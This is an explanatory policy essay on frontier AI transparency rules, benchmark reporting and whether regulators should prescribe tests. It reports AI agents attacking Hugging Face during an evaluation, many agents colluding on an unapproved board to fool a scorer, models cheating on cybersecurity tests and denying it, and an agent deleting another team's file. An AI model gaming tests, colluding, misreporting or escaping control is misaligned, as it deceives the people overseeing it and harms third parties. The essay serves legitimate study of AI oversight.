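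An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the state rules stand unless Congress overrides them or a court strikes them down. Neither appears to have happened to these three laws by early December 2026. SB 53 provides that it doesn't apply where federal law pre-empts it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect created a national standard, because developers will offer the same models across the country.

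The state laws also let a developer follow a federal incident-reporting rule instead of the state's own, if the state has designated the federal rule as equivalent or stricter. New York would still receive copies of the reports. California, however, could designate a federal rule that requires no reports to the state, and its officials might then have to rely on the federal government to learn about an incident.

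### Federal testing without public disclosure

While opposing state regulation, the administration set up its own system for examining models. An executive order of June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" under which developers would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict foreigners' access to sensitive technology, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. They became available again on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports an assessment that this amounts to licensing in practice.

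The order is voluntary, but a developer that has seen a competitor lose its best products for 19 days may not feel free to refuse. It also has little guidance. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reports that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework in early November. British financial firms also faced unpredictable enforcement, but they could read the regulator's principles.

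Government testing may still be more rigorous than any testing a developer publishes. Officials may know things about weapons or cyberattacks that a company doesn't, and they can act on a bad result before the public gets the model. But because the testing is secret, outsiders can't judge how rigorous it is. They can't compare the results for two models, check whether officials applied the same test to both, or tell whether a delay had a technical or a political reason.

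The government could publish the framework's basic rules without revealing how to misuse any model. These rules include which models it examines, what risks it tests for and who can delay a release. It could also confirm afterwards that it had tested a particular model. Publishing a dangerous test result is different because it could help an attacker.

SB 53 may make a little of this public. A large developer has to state how much third-party evaluators took part in its risk assessments, and a government tester could reasonably count as one. But the developer could redact that information on national security grounds, and the law doesn't make clear whether the developer's report should include tests that the government ran for its own purposes.

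## What frontier developers have disclosed under these rules

AI companies were becoming less open just before the state laws took effect, according to the Foundation Model Transparency Index, an annual scorecard led by Stanford researchers. Their average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in December 2025. California's SB 53 took effect the following month. Within weeks, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking the safety framework that the law required it to follow.

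### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) lists 100 indicators of what a developer might make public, and a developer earns one point for each indicator it satisfies. The indicators cover the data, computing power and other resources that go into a model, the model itself, and its distribution and use.

| Edition | Companies | Average score | What changed |
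|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | First edition |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | Developers supplied reports on the indicators |
| 2025 | 13 | 40 or 41 | New and stricter indicators, and four new companies |

The rise in the average score in 2024 may overstate the industry's progress. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) averages scores for only the 14 developers that supplied reports, out of 19 contacted. Scores rose in all three areas that the indicators cover, and the researchers suggested that the index itself was helping to make companies more open.

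In the next edition, Meta fell from 60 points to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18 (Stanford University, 2025). But this was also the first edition to change the indicators, and the researchers made several of them stricter so that companies would earn points only for useful information. A company that published the same material in both years could therefore have lost points.

The mix of companies also changed, with DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney added in 2025. If those four averaged 20 points, the other nine must have averaged about 49, and adding the four would have lowered the overall average by nine points. The researchers could separate the effect of the new companies from that of the new indicators by scoring one year's disclosures against both the old and the new indicators. Without that, the fall from 58 to 40 is weak evidence that the typical company became more secretive. Stanford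 CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gives the new average as 41, four points above the 2023 average, and that comparison calls for the same caution.

The pattern within a single edition is more reliable. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that companies tended to disclose the results of tests for capabilities and risks, but were much less open about four things a reader needs in order to judge those results:

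- how they ran the tests
- what part outsiders played
- whether anyone else could reproduce the results
- how far the test questions overlapped with the training data

SB 53 directly addresses only the second of these, by requiring large developers to state how much outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments. A developer can comply with the law without making the other three clear to readers.

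IBM scored highest in 2025, while five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers, ranked in the middle. The researchers suspect that large companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one. Stanford HAI adds that a company's score seems to depend much more on its own choice to value openness than on industry-wide incentives. If so, a legal duty could have the most effect on the lowest-ranked companies.

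The index counts how many subjects a company covers, so it can't show whether the company's statements are true. The 2025 edition came too early to show any effect of the state laws or European enforcement, but it provides a baseline for later editions that keep the same indicators.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said it was the first model to be rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The framework requires safeguards to prevent such models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards. If it did, it violated SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own frameworks.

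OpenAI denied violating California's new AI safety law. It said the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex had clarified it (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). OpenAI reads the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only if high cybersecurity risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It concluded from indirect tests and its own experts' judgment that the model lacked that ability.

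The two sides therefore disagreed about what the framework meant and about what the model could do. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, didn't find the documents ambiguous. The stronger part of the Midas Project's complaint is that even if they were, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. SB 53 lets a developer change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons, but OpenAI said it was only explaining the old one. If developers can decide what a promise means in the same document that announces a release, the promise gives the public little protection.

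The second point is harder to judge from outside. The Midas Project noted that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for autonomous tasks. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and was relying on substitute measures while it developed better tests. SB 53 lets developers choose how to define and measure autonomy, so outsiders who doubt OpenAI's conclusion have no official definition to check it against and can't rerun the tests.

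Still, the complaint was possible only because OpenAI had made a fairly specific promise, which gives other developers a reason to keep their frameworks vague. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, said SB 53 requires little more than that developers choose their own plan and be honest about it.

The California Attorney General's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation. For a company of OpenAI's size, a fine would matter less than a ruling on who decides what an unclear framework means.

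In Europe, the AI Office sent companies formal requests for information in August, covering safety as well as transparency. Companies send their replies to the Office, so the replies may inform it without adding much to what the public can read.

### What became public about the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a widely used repository of open-source AI tools, while taking a cybersecurity test. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that about 1,200 AI agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to fool the test's automatic scorer. KQED reports that the attack involved more than 17,000 automated actions within hours, and that the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased OpenAI model.

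Hugging Face, the victim of the attack, first disclosed it publicly on 16 July, and OpenAI confirmed its involvement five days later. On 26 August OpenAI published *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) with a technical report, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published the results of an outside investigation it carried out with Redwood Research.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that OpenAI's report, unlike METR's, quoted almost none of the models' reasoning. Mowshowitz often criticizes the company, but this objection doesn't depend on trusting the critic. With only a summary, readers can accept or reject the investigator's explanation of why the models attacked, but they can't check it against the models' reasoning.

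It isn't clear that SB 53 required OpenAI to report any of this. Callahan argues in *OpenAI’s Rogue Agent Breach Exposes a Regulatory Vacuum California Can’t Close* that the law's disclosure duty doesn't cover models that escape during an evaluation. That claim is probably too broad, because the law exempts deception only in tests designed to provoke it, and this test measured hacking skill. The law's narrow definition of an incident is a stronger reason to doubt that OpenAI had to report. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and OpenAI would be the first to judge whether any deception had raised the risk enough to count.

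Any incident report to California would be confidential, and SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to publish a model report for its unreleased model. The most detailed public information came from Hugging Face, from OpenAI's voluntary disclosures, and from investigators to whom OpenAI gave access. A company with a less visible victim might have disclosed much less.

The attack led OpenAI to call in August for California to go further than SB 53, a law it had lobbied against the year before (Fortune, 2026). One expert told the magazine that stricter rules might also help OpenAI by hindering its competitors. In September OpenAI introduced its own framework for reporting misalignment and disclosed six more incidents (Wheatley, 2026).

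Readers can't use those six incidents to rank OpenAI against other developers. A company that monitors its models closely will find more incidents than one that doesn't, and a company with no reporting framework may publish none. Comparing developers would require them all to use the same definition of an incident and to state how much activity they had examined.

### One model with two scores

Even an honestly reported test result can mislead readers who don't know how the test was run. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which a model must work out the rules and goal of unfamiliar games. The same model scored 70.3% on the benchmark's standard setup, according to figures from ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

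The difference came from the harness, which The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes as the software around a model that controls its tools and memory. ARC Prize's standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface. Between moves, the model keeps only its own written notes. The alternative, called the Provider Adapter, uses features OpenAI built for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that earlier work isn't lost.

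The most complete figures are for the previous version, GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's scores on both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before acting.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
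| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Someone could truthfully report any of twelve ARC-AGI-3 scores for OpenAI's model, ranging from 17.5% to 99.9%. The effort setting greatly affects the score with the standard harness but hardly changes it with the adapter. Oddly, with the standard harness, the model did better with no reasoning than with a little. OpenAI used the highest score for its launch, writing in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". ARC Prize published the results for both the standard harness and the adapter the same day.

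OpenAI and ARC Prize had already argued about the setup in July. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8% in the official harness, which discarded its reasoning after each action. OpenAI objected that commercial developers adapt the harness to each model, so a generic one understates what a model can do. ARC Prize replied that a standard approach without company-specific settings made comparisons fair. It has since decided to report both results on its leaderboard, clearly labelled.

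The labels matter because the choice of harness can change which model comes first. ARC Prize's *Results* page, which gives one figure per release and doesn't name the harness, shows 100% for GPT-6.2 and 97.72% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, almost nine points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra.

The standard harness is better for comparing models under identical conditions, while the adapter comes closer to what a customer using OpenAI's own features would get. For a dangerous ability, the adapter's results are usually more urgent, because someone planning an attack will use whatever setup works best.

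Developers also have an incentive to report low scores on tests of dangerous capabilities, such as planning a biological attack, whereas OpenAI had an incentive to publish its highest ARC-AGI-3 score. Suppose a developer's framework treats 80% on such a test as dangerous, and its model would score 70% with a generic setup and 100% with an adapted one. Under SB 53, the developer could run the test with only the generic setup, truthfully report 70%, and release the model without extra safeguards.

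### What a reader needs to know about a test

ARC Prize's post on GPT-6 Astra presents its results in a way that outsiders can interpret. It identifies the harness and effort setting behind each score, gives the cost of each run, and separates the private test games from the public ones. As a human reference point, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and recorded the median number of actions people needed on each level. ARC Prize also warns that the games are closed-ended and simpler than the real world. The post doesn't give margins of error, which might have helped explain why the model scored lower with low effort than with none.

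Reports on tests for chemical and biological dangers need at least as much detail. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) proposes a reporting standard for these tests, which developers can use as a checklist when writing model reports. Its three lead authors each started from an earlier checklist and, working separately, added shortcomings they had noticed in recent reports and details they thought a reader would need. Specialists in transparency standards, test design, and the misuse of chemistry and biology then reviewed the result.

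A reviewer gives a report one point for each criterion it satisfies, half a point for each it partly satisfies, and nothing otherwise. A report that fully satisfied ten of 20 criteria and partly satisfied six would earn 13 points. The total makes reports easier to compare, but it can hide the omission that matters most. In the example with a danger threshold of 80%, a report that left out the harness could mislead readers about the risk even if it met every other criterion.

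STREAM mainly specifies what a report should contain. Developers may still run different tests, as long as they describe them well enough for an expert to see how they differ. Its creators expect to revise it as testing improves, which is much easier with a voluntary standard than with a statute.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied the STREAM standard to three frontier model reports from spring 2025 to find where small changes in reporting would noticeably help readers and which recommendations developers might find hard to follow. All three reports predate STREAM, so their gaps don't count as failures to comply with it. They also predate SB 53, so repeating the comparison with 2026 reports could show whether the law has made a difference.

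A pass rate also means little unless the tester has checked for cheating. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes an audit of 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks, with 1,518 individually checked records. Some models searched the internet for published solutions, and others read the answers from the testing system's files. On average, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks under ordinary instructions, but only 26.1% without cheating. Stricter instructions reduced cheating overall but did not end it, and they made four models cheat more.

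Kouremetis contrasts this with Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which reported nearly perfect pass rates on the Cybench hacking test without an audit for cheating. Without an audit, a reader can't tell how much of the score came from hacking skill, though its absence doesn't prove the model cheated. This matters for safety because a model that cheats may be a weaker hacker than its score implies but more willing to break rules.

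Estimates of cheating need the same care as other results. Kouremetis cites an earlier government audit that found cheating in 0.3% of Cybench records and another study that found it in 3.4% of successful ones. Some of the gap could arise because the audit counted all records and the study counted only successful ones.

### Outside tests on a common setup

Outside testers can solve some of these problems by testing every model with the same procedure. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested five frontier models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and most didn't admit it when asked. A developer that relied on its model's own account of how it had passed a test would often have been misled.

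The security company Gray Swan launched a much broader comparison, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, at the start of December 2026. It contains 78 model reports and 17 benchmarks, which the company designs and runs itself. The table shows three results for some recent models. The cheating column gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. The other two give the chance that a single attempt to bypass a model's safeguards would succeed.

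| Model | Cheating | Chemical weapons safeguards broken | Biological weapons safeguards broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 5.7% | 6.2% |

In one of the cheating scenarios, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most often, in 62.8% of runs, followed by xAI's Grok 4.7 at 50.9%. Differences this large would be very hard to find by reading the developers' own reports, because each developer picks its own scenarios and definition of cheating.

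Smaller differences are less certain. Faisal reports that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. The top of that range almost reaches Gemini 4 Neon's score, which is also uncertain, so the tracker doesn't firmly establish which of the two cheats less. The order also changes with the test. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting instructions hidden in the material they read.

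The chance of getting past a model's safeguards depends on the number of attempts. If attempts were independent, someone who tried 15 times would have about a 19% chance of getting past GPT-6.2 Astra's chemical weapons safeguards and a 59% chance of getting past Gemini 4 Neon's. Real attempts aren't independent, since an attacker learns from failures, and Gray Swan found that these safeguards weaken under sustained pressure. A buyer who looked only at the single-attempt figures might think both models were nearly safe.

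Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers can't train on them. This protects the results but stops outsiders from checking whether the questions are fair. The company also has a commercial interest, because it sells private evaluations to AI developers, though it pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest. Auditors of hiring software in New York had a more direct conflict, because the employer whose software they were checking paid for the audit.

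A common setup can also treat models unequally if it suits one company's features better than another's, as the argument over ARC-AGI-3 showed. A model may behave better when it recognises a test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) discusses this problem for the company's own fixed tests, and there is no reason to think that outside tests are free of it. OpenAI also monitors its models during training and internal use. Gray Swan tests models as developers release them, so its tracker could not have covered the unreleased model that took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

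## Proposals for when frontier rules should name a method

A model can get different scores on the same test, depending on the software around it and how much it reasons. Lawmakers could remove much of that variation by prescribing the test and its setup. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) advised governments to start instead with broad principles, such as reducing risks to an acceptable level, and to have regulators and independent experts closely monitor how developers follow them. Governments would add specific rules as good practice emerged and regulators gained expertise. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), which cites their work, proposes a similar approach for Britain.

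### How much detail each requirement can bear

Schuett and colleagues judge each requirement separately, because a single law can sensibly be strict about some things and open about others. They first ask how much detail a requirement can reasonably include, which depends on how well people understand the risk, whether anyone knows what behaviour would reduce it, how much legal certainty matters, and how closely companies' interests match the public's.

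They then ask whether a legislature, a regulator or a standards body should supply the detail. The best choice is a body that has the expertise, can update the requirement quickly and shares the public's interests. A higher body that delegates the work should be able to oversee the result.

Schuett and colleagues applied these questions to nine safety practices from a 2023 British government paper. They reached nearly opposite answers for reporting and testing.

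| Question | What developers report | How developers test |
|---|---|---|
| Is good practice clear? | Fairly clear, since model cards are already common | No, testing is "more art than science" |
| Who could write the detail? | Regulators, who routinely collect information | Developers, who know their own models best |
| Why might developers fall short? | They want to protect intellectual property | Competition pushes them to spend too little on safety |
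| Recommendation | Quite specific | Abstract, even in voluntary standards |

California's SB 53 similarly lists what a model report must cover and leaves the choice of tests to the developer.

The case for leaving test methods open depends heavily on elicitation, which means getting a model to show everything it can do through prompts, tools or extra training. The best techniques can differ greatly between models, and a developer's own staff are the most likely to know them. But those staff work for a company that benefits from a low score when a test measures a dangerous ability. Schuett and colleagues accept that developers' interests diverge from the public's. They find it unclear whether this favours rules or principles, since a company that would interpret a principle in its own favour would probably also look for loopholes in a rule. They rely on close oversight to deal with both problems.

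### What close oversight requires

Under this plan, regulators must be able to tell a good safety policy from a poor one and make the developer correct a poor one. Schuett and colleagues suggest that, before releasing a system, developers could be required to submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough. They also suggest that some regulators could work permanently in developers' offices, though they warn that industry may capture its regulators.

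They assume that judging a company's methods is easier than writing them. This is plausible, because an inspector can see that one attempt per task is too few without knowing the ideal number. But a regulator has to write a method only occasionally, and has to judge methods every time a developer releases a model. If a regulator employs ten specialists who each work 45 weeks a year, and a thorough review of one safety case takes 25 weeks of their combined time, they could review 18 models a year if they did nothing else.

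New York's AI office has only just started hiring full-time staff, so it can hardly provide the oversight that would justify letting companies choose their own methods yet. A weak regulator will also struggle to enforce detailed rules, as New York City did with hiring software, but outsiders can do some of the checking when a rule is detailed. Researchers could spot the missing website lists in Europe's training data summaries, but nobody outside a company can easily show that its testing was inadequate.

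A regime can also move from rules to principles. American nuclear regulators started with specific requirements and began relaxing them in the 1990s, after the requirements had proved burdensome and had not prevented accidents such as Three Mile Island. Schuett and colleagues point out that the US military had developed nuclear technology, so regulators at first knew more than the industry. AI regulators start with less knowledge than the companies they oversee.

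### The case for naming tests now

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that twelve companies had published frontier safety policies by December 2025. It cites an Oxford analysis that found the policies increasingly similar in structure but often different in terminology and detail. A regulator comparing two policies must first work out whether their danger thresholds mean the same thing. If both companies had to run the same test in the same way, the regulator could compare the results directly.

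A named test is also easier to enforce, because proving that a company didn't run it takes much less argument than proving that its evaluations were not "appropriate". OpenAI's critics had no such test to cite in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex.

Naming the test also leaves less room for selective reporting. Suppose a model is dangerous enough to need extra safeguards, but any one version of a test has a one-in-three chance of putting it below the threshold. A developer that must use a prescribed version has a one-in-three chance of avoiding the safeguards. If it can instead run five equally defensible versions with independent results and report whichever it likes, the chance that at least one result falls below the threshold is 1 − (2/3)⁵, or 87%.

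Schuett and colleagues say they would favour more rules if people outside the leading companies could develop safety measures comparably well. That condition is closer to being met than it was in 2024. The UK's AI Security Institute and Gray Swan each run the same tests on several companies' models. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes an assessment in which the evaluator had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

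### How quickly tests age

The strongest practical objection is that a good test may not stay good for long. ARC-AGI-2 asks models to solve unfamiliar visual puzzles. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet et al., 2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 scored 3% in May 2025. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% in November 2026, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by Mowshowitz. Small teams made similar progress. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score in the benchmark's public contest rose from 24.03% to 91.25% in a year, and that anyone can run the winning programs offline.

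SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, lasted about as long. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (August 2024) presented it as part of the company's work on its Preparedness Framework, in which a model's ability to complete software tasks on its own helped define a risk level. Eighteen months later, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had stopped reporting scores on it and urged others to do the same. The research group Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

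OpenAI gave two reasons. Engineers had audited 138 problems that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82. Some tests required a function name that the problem never mentioned, so they rejected correct answers. Others checked for features the problem didn't ask for. The faulty problems make up about 16% of the whole set, so a model that solved only the sound problems would score at most 84%. The best published score was already 80.9%.

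The second reason was that models had been trained on some of the answers. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, over up to 15 turns per problem. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem. OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had been trained on.

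These faults would distort a danger test in opposite directions. A model that has memorised the answers would look more capable than it is, so its developer might add safeguards it doesn't need, while a test that rejects correct answers would make a model look safer than it is.

A test can still be useful to a regulator when every leading model scores highly on it. For example, a law that required safeguards for any model scoring above 50% on a sound test of hacking skill would still work if every leading model scored 95%. But the regulator could no longer use the test to tell which of those models was the most dangerous.

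METR's measurements show that the tests themselves also become harder to build. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that this horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold each year. The tasks behind the original estimates mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), so METR had to add longer ones. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that by spring, Claude Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest tasks, and METR could say only that its horizon lay between 5 and 66 hours.

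The November update also added open-ended tasks, which software can't mark. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and that the METR researchers who scored the designs found none of them useful. This test would be harder to prescribe in law than a formula, because the law would also have to specify who the judges were and how they should resolve disagreements.

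A numerical threshold based on time horizons would also be uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, but the horizons themselves were less stable. If METR's human completion times were systematically wrong by as much as people typically differ from one another, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3. The true value of a reported ten-hour horizon could then be about 4 or 23 hours.

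At the current rate of doubling, an error of that size equals about four months of progress. A law with a ten-hour threshold might therefore apply to a developer's models four months too early or too late. That would matter little if the law required developers to publish a report, but a great deal if it banned them from releasing the model.

Equal increases in the horizon may not mean equal increases in ability either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that going from three minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Fithian recommends reading the horizon alongside plots of how well it fits the data. A disclosure rule could require developers to publish these plots with the horizon.

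### Who can change the test

These examples count strongly against naming a test in a statute. California's AB 2013, on training data, took effect two years after it was introduced. At that speed, a bill naming SWE-bench Verified and introduced the day OpenAI released the test would take effect six months after OpenAI abandoned it.

They count much less against a list of tests that a regulator can revise. When OpenAI criticised SWE-bench Verified, it recommended in the same post using a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, until better ones existed. A regulator would take longer to change a test, but it wouldn't have to wait for a legislature. New York's AI office could probably maintain such a list under its power to add reporting requirements.

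Leaving the updates to developers is faster still, but they may drop a test for the wrong reason. OpenAI published its evidence against SWE-bench Verified, but under SB 53 a developer could remove a test from its framework because it expected a bad result, as long as it published some justification.

Faster updates don't help where nobody has a good test. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control. Companies publish results on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on them. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, expects that the industry will eventually need shared technical standards, but companies and outside investigators would first have to publish far more evidence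 about the risk and which precautions work.

Whether a rule should name a method depends on the risk. Outside testers already compare models' hacking behaviour and their resistance to requests for help with weapons, and a regulator could adopt such tests and revise them each year. A prescribed test for loss of control would probably give precise results but measure the wrong thing.

Each revision also makes it harder to compare one year's models with the next year's. The regulator could reduce this problem by having developers run both the old and new tests for one year.

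### Fixed fields and open methods

Schuett and colleagues come closest to recommending a compromise in which rules specify what developers must report about their tests but let them choose the tests. The voluntary STREAM checklist does this in detail for chemical and biological risks. A law could likewise require every model report to state the software setup, the number of attempts and the results of all the versions the developer ran. One developer could still use one attempt and another ten, but readers would know why their scores differed.

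The main weakness is that a developer can complete every field truthfully after running a weak test. A law could partly fix this with a relative requirement, such as making a developer test dangerous abilities with at least the setup that produced the best score in its own advertising. OpenAI would then have to use its adapted ARC-AGI-3 harness as well as any simpler one. The requirement wouldn't become outdated when the software changed, but it wouldn't always be enough, because a setup that suits puzzle games may not suit biology.

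### Standards that give a presumption of compliance

EU law often presumes that a company that follows an official technical standard has complied with the law behind it. A company may use another method but has to show that the method is adequate. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice already works in a similar way for developers that sign it. A standard for frontier testing could prescribe methods in detail and still let developers use better ones.

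Its main weakness is the process of writing standards. Schuett and colleagues warn that it can be slow, especially when many parties have to agree, and that companies that want to keep compliance costs low may dominate it. The presumption could then protect developers that use an outdated test. If SWE-bench Verified had been part of such a standard, a developer could have kept relying on it after February 2026. Schuett and colleagues suggest that regulators keep the power to decide whether a standard earns the presumption. Regulators would also need to be able to withdraw the presumption quickly when a standard becomes outdated.

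### Comply or explain, with an expiry date

Custers and Heijne proposed a "comply-or-explain" rule for companies that withhold information about automated decisions, but it could also apply to tests. The regulator would name a default test, and a developer that used a different one would have to give detailed reasons. This suits a field in which the regulator may well be wrong. But developers would soon learn which reasons the regulator accepts and repeat them. A stricter version would make developers run the default test anyway and publish both results, as ARC Prize now does for its two harnesses.

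Review clauses require someone to reconsider a rule at set times, and California's legislature included one for SB 53's definitions. But the state agency can only recommend changes, so an outdated definition stays in force until the legislature acts. *From Turing to Tomorrow* goes further and calls for a regulator that can adapt the rules itself, so that they don't "ossify".

A sunset clause stops an outdated requirement from staying in force by ending it on a fixed date unless someone renews it. But a developer that dislikes a useful test could then end it just by delaying the renewal. The ARC-AGI-2 contest had a more suitable trigger. It was to end when an entry passed 85%, and four did so in 2026. A regulator could retire a test used to rank models once several models had passed a set score, but keep it in force until a replacement was ready.

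### Confidential access

A regulator or auditor can examine the models and internal records directly instead of relying on published scores. Schuett and colleagues favour this for regulators, and METR already does it with developers' agreement. METR assessed the four companies' internal models and concluded that AI agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without people's knowledge. Outsiders could hardly have reached that conclusion from the companies' model reports.

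The main weakness is that readers have to trust the examiner. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could help other developers. METR acknowledged that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have reached a different conclusion from it.

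Cotra argues that examiners should publish as much of their evidence as possible, partly so that outsiders can judge the examiners. Otherwise a company could hire a friendly examiner and nobody would know. Cotra accepts that some secrecy is unavoidable and notes that METR's report on the Hugging Face attack left out the investigators' prompts and code.

METR had secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended heavily on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. A similar table in each redacted audit report published under Illinois's law would show readers which of the auditor's conclusions they could check.
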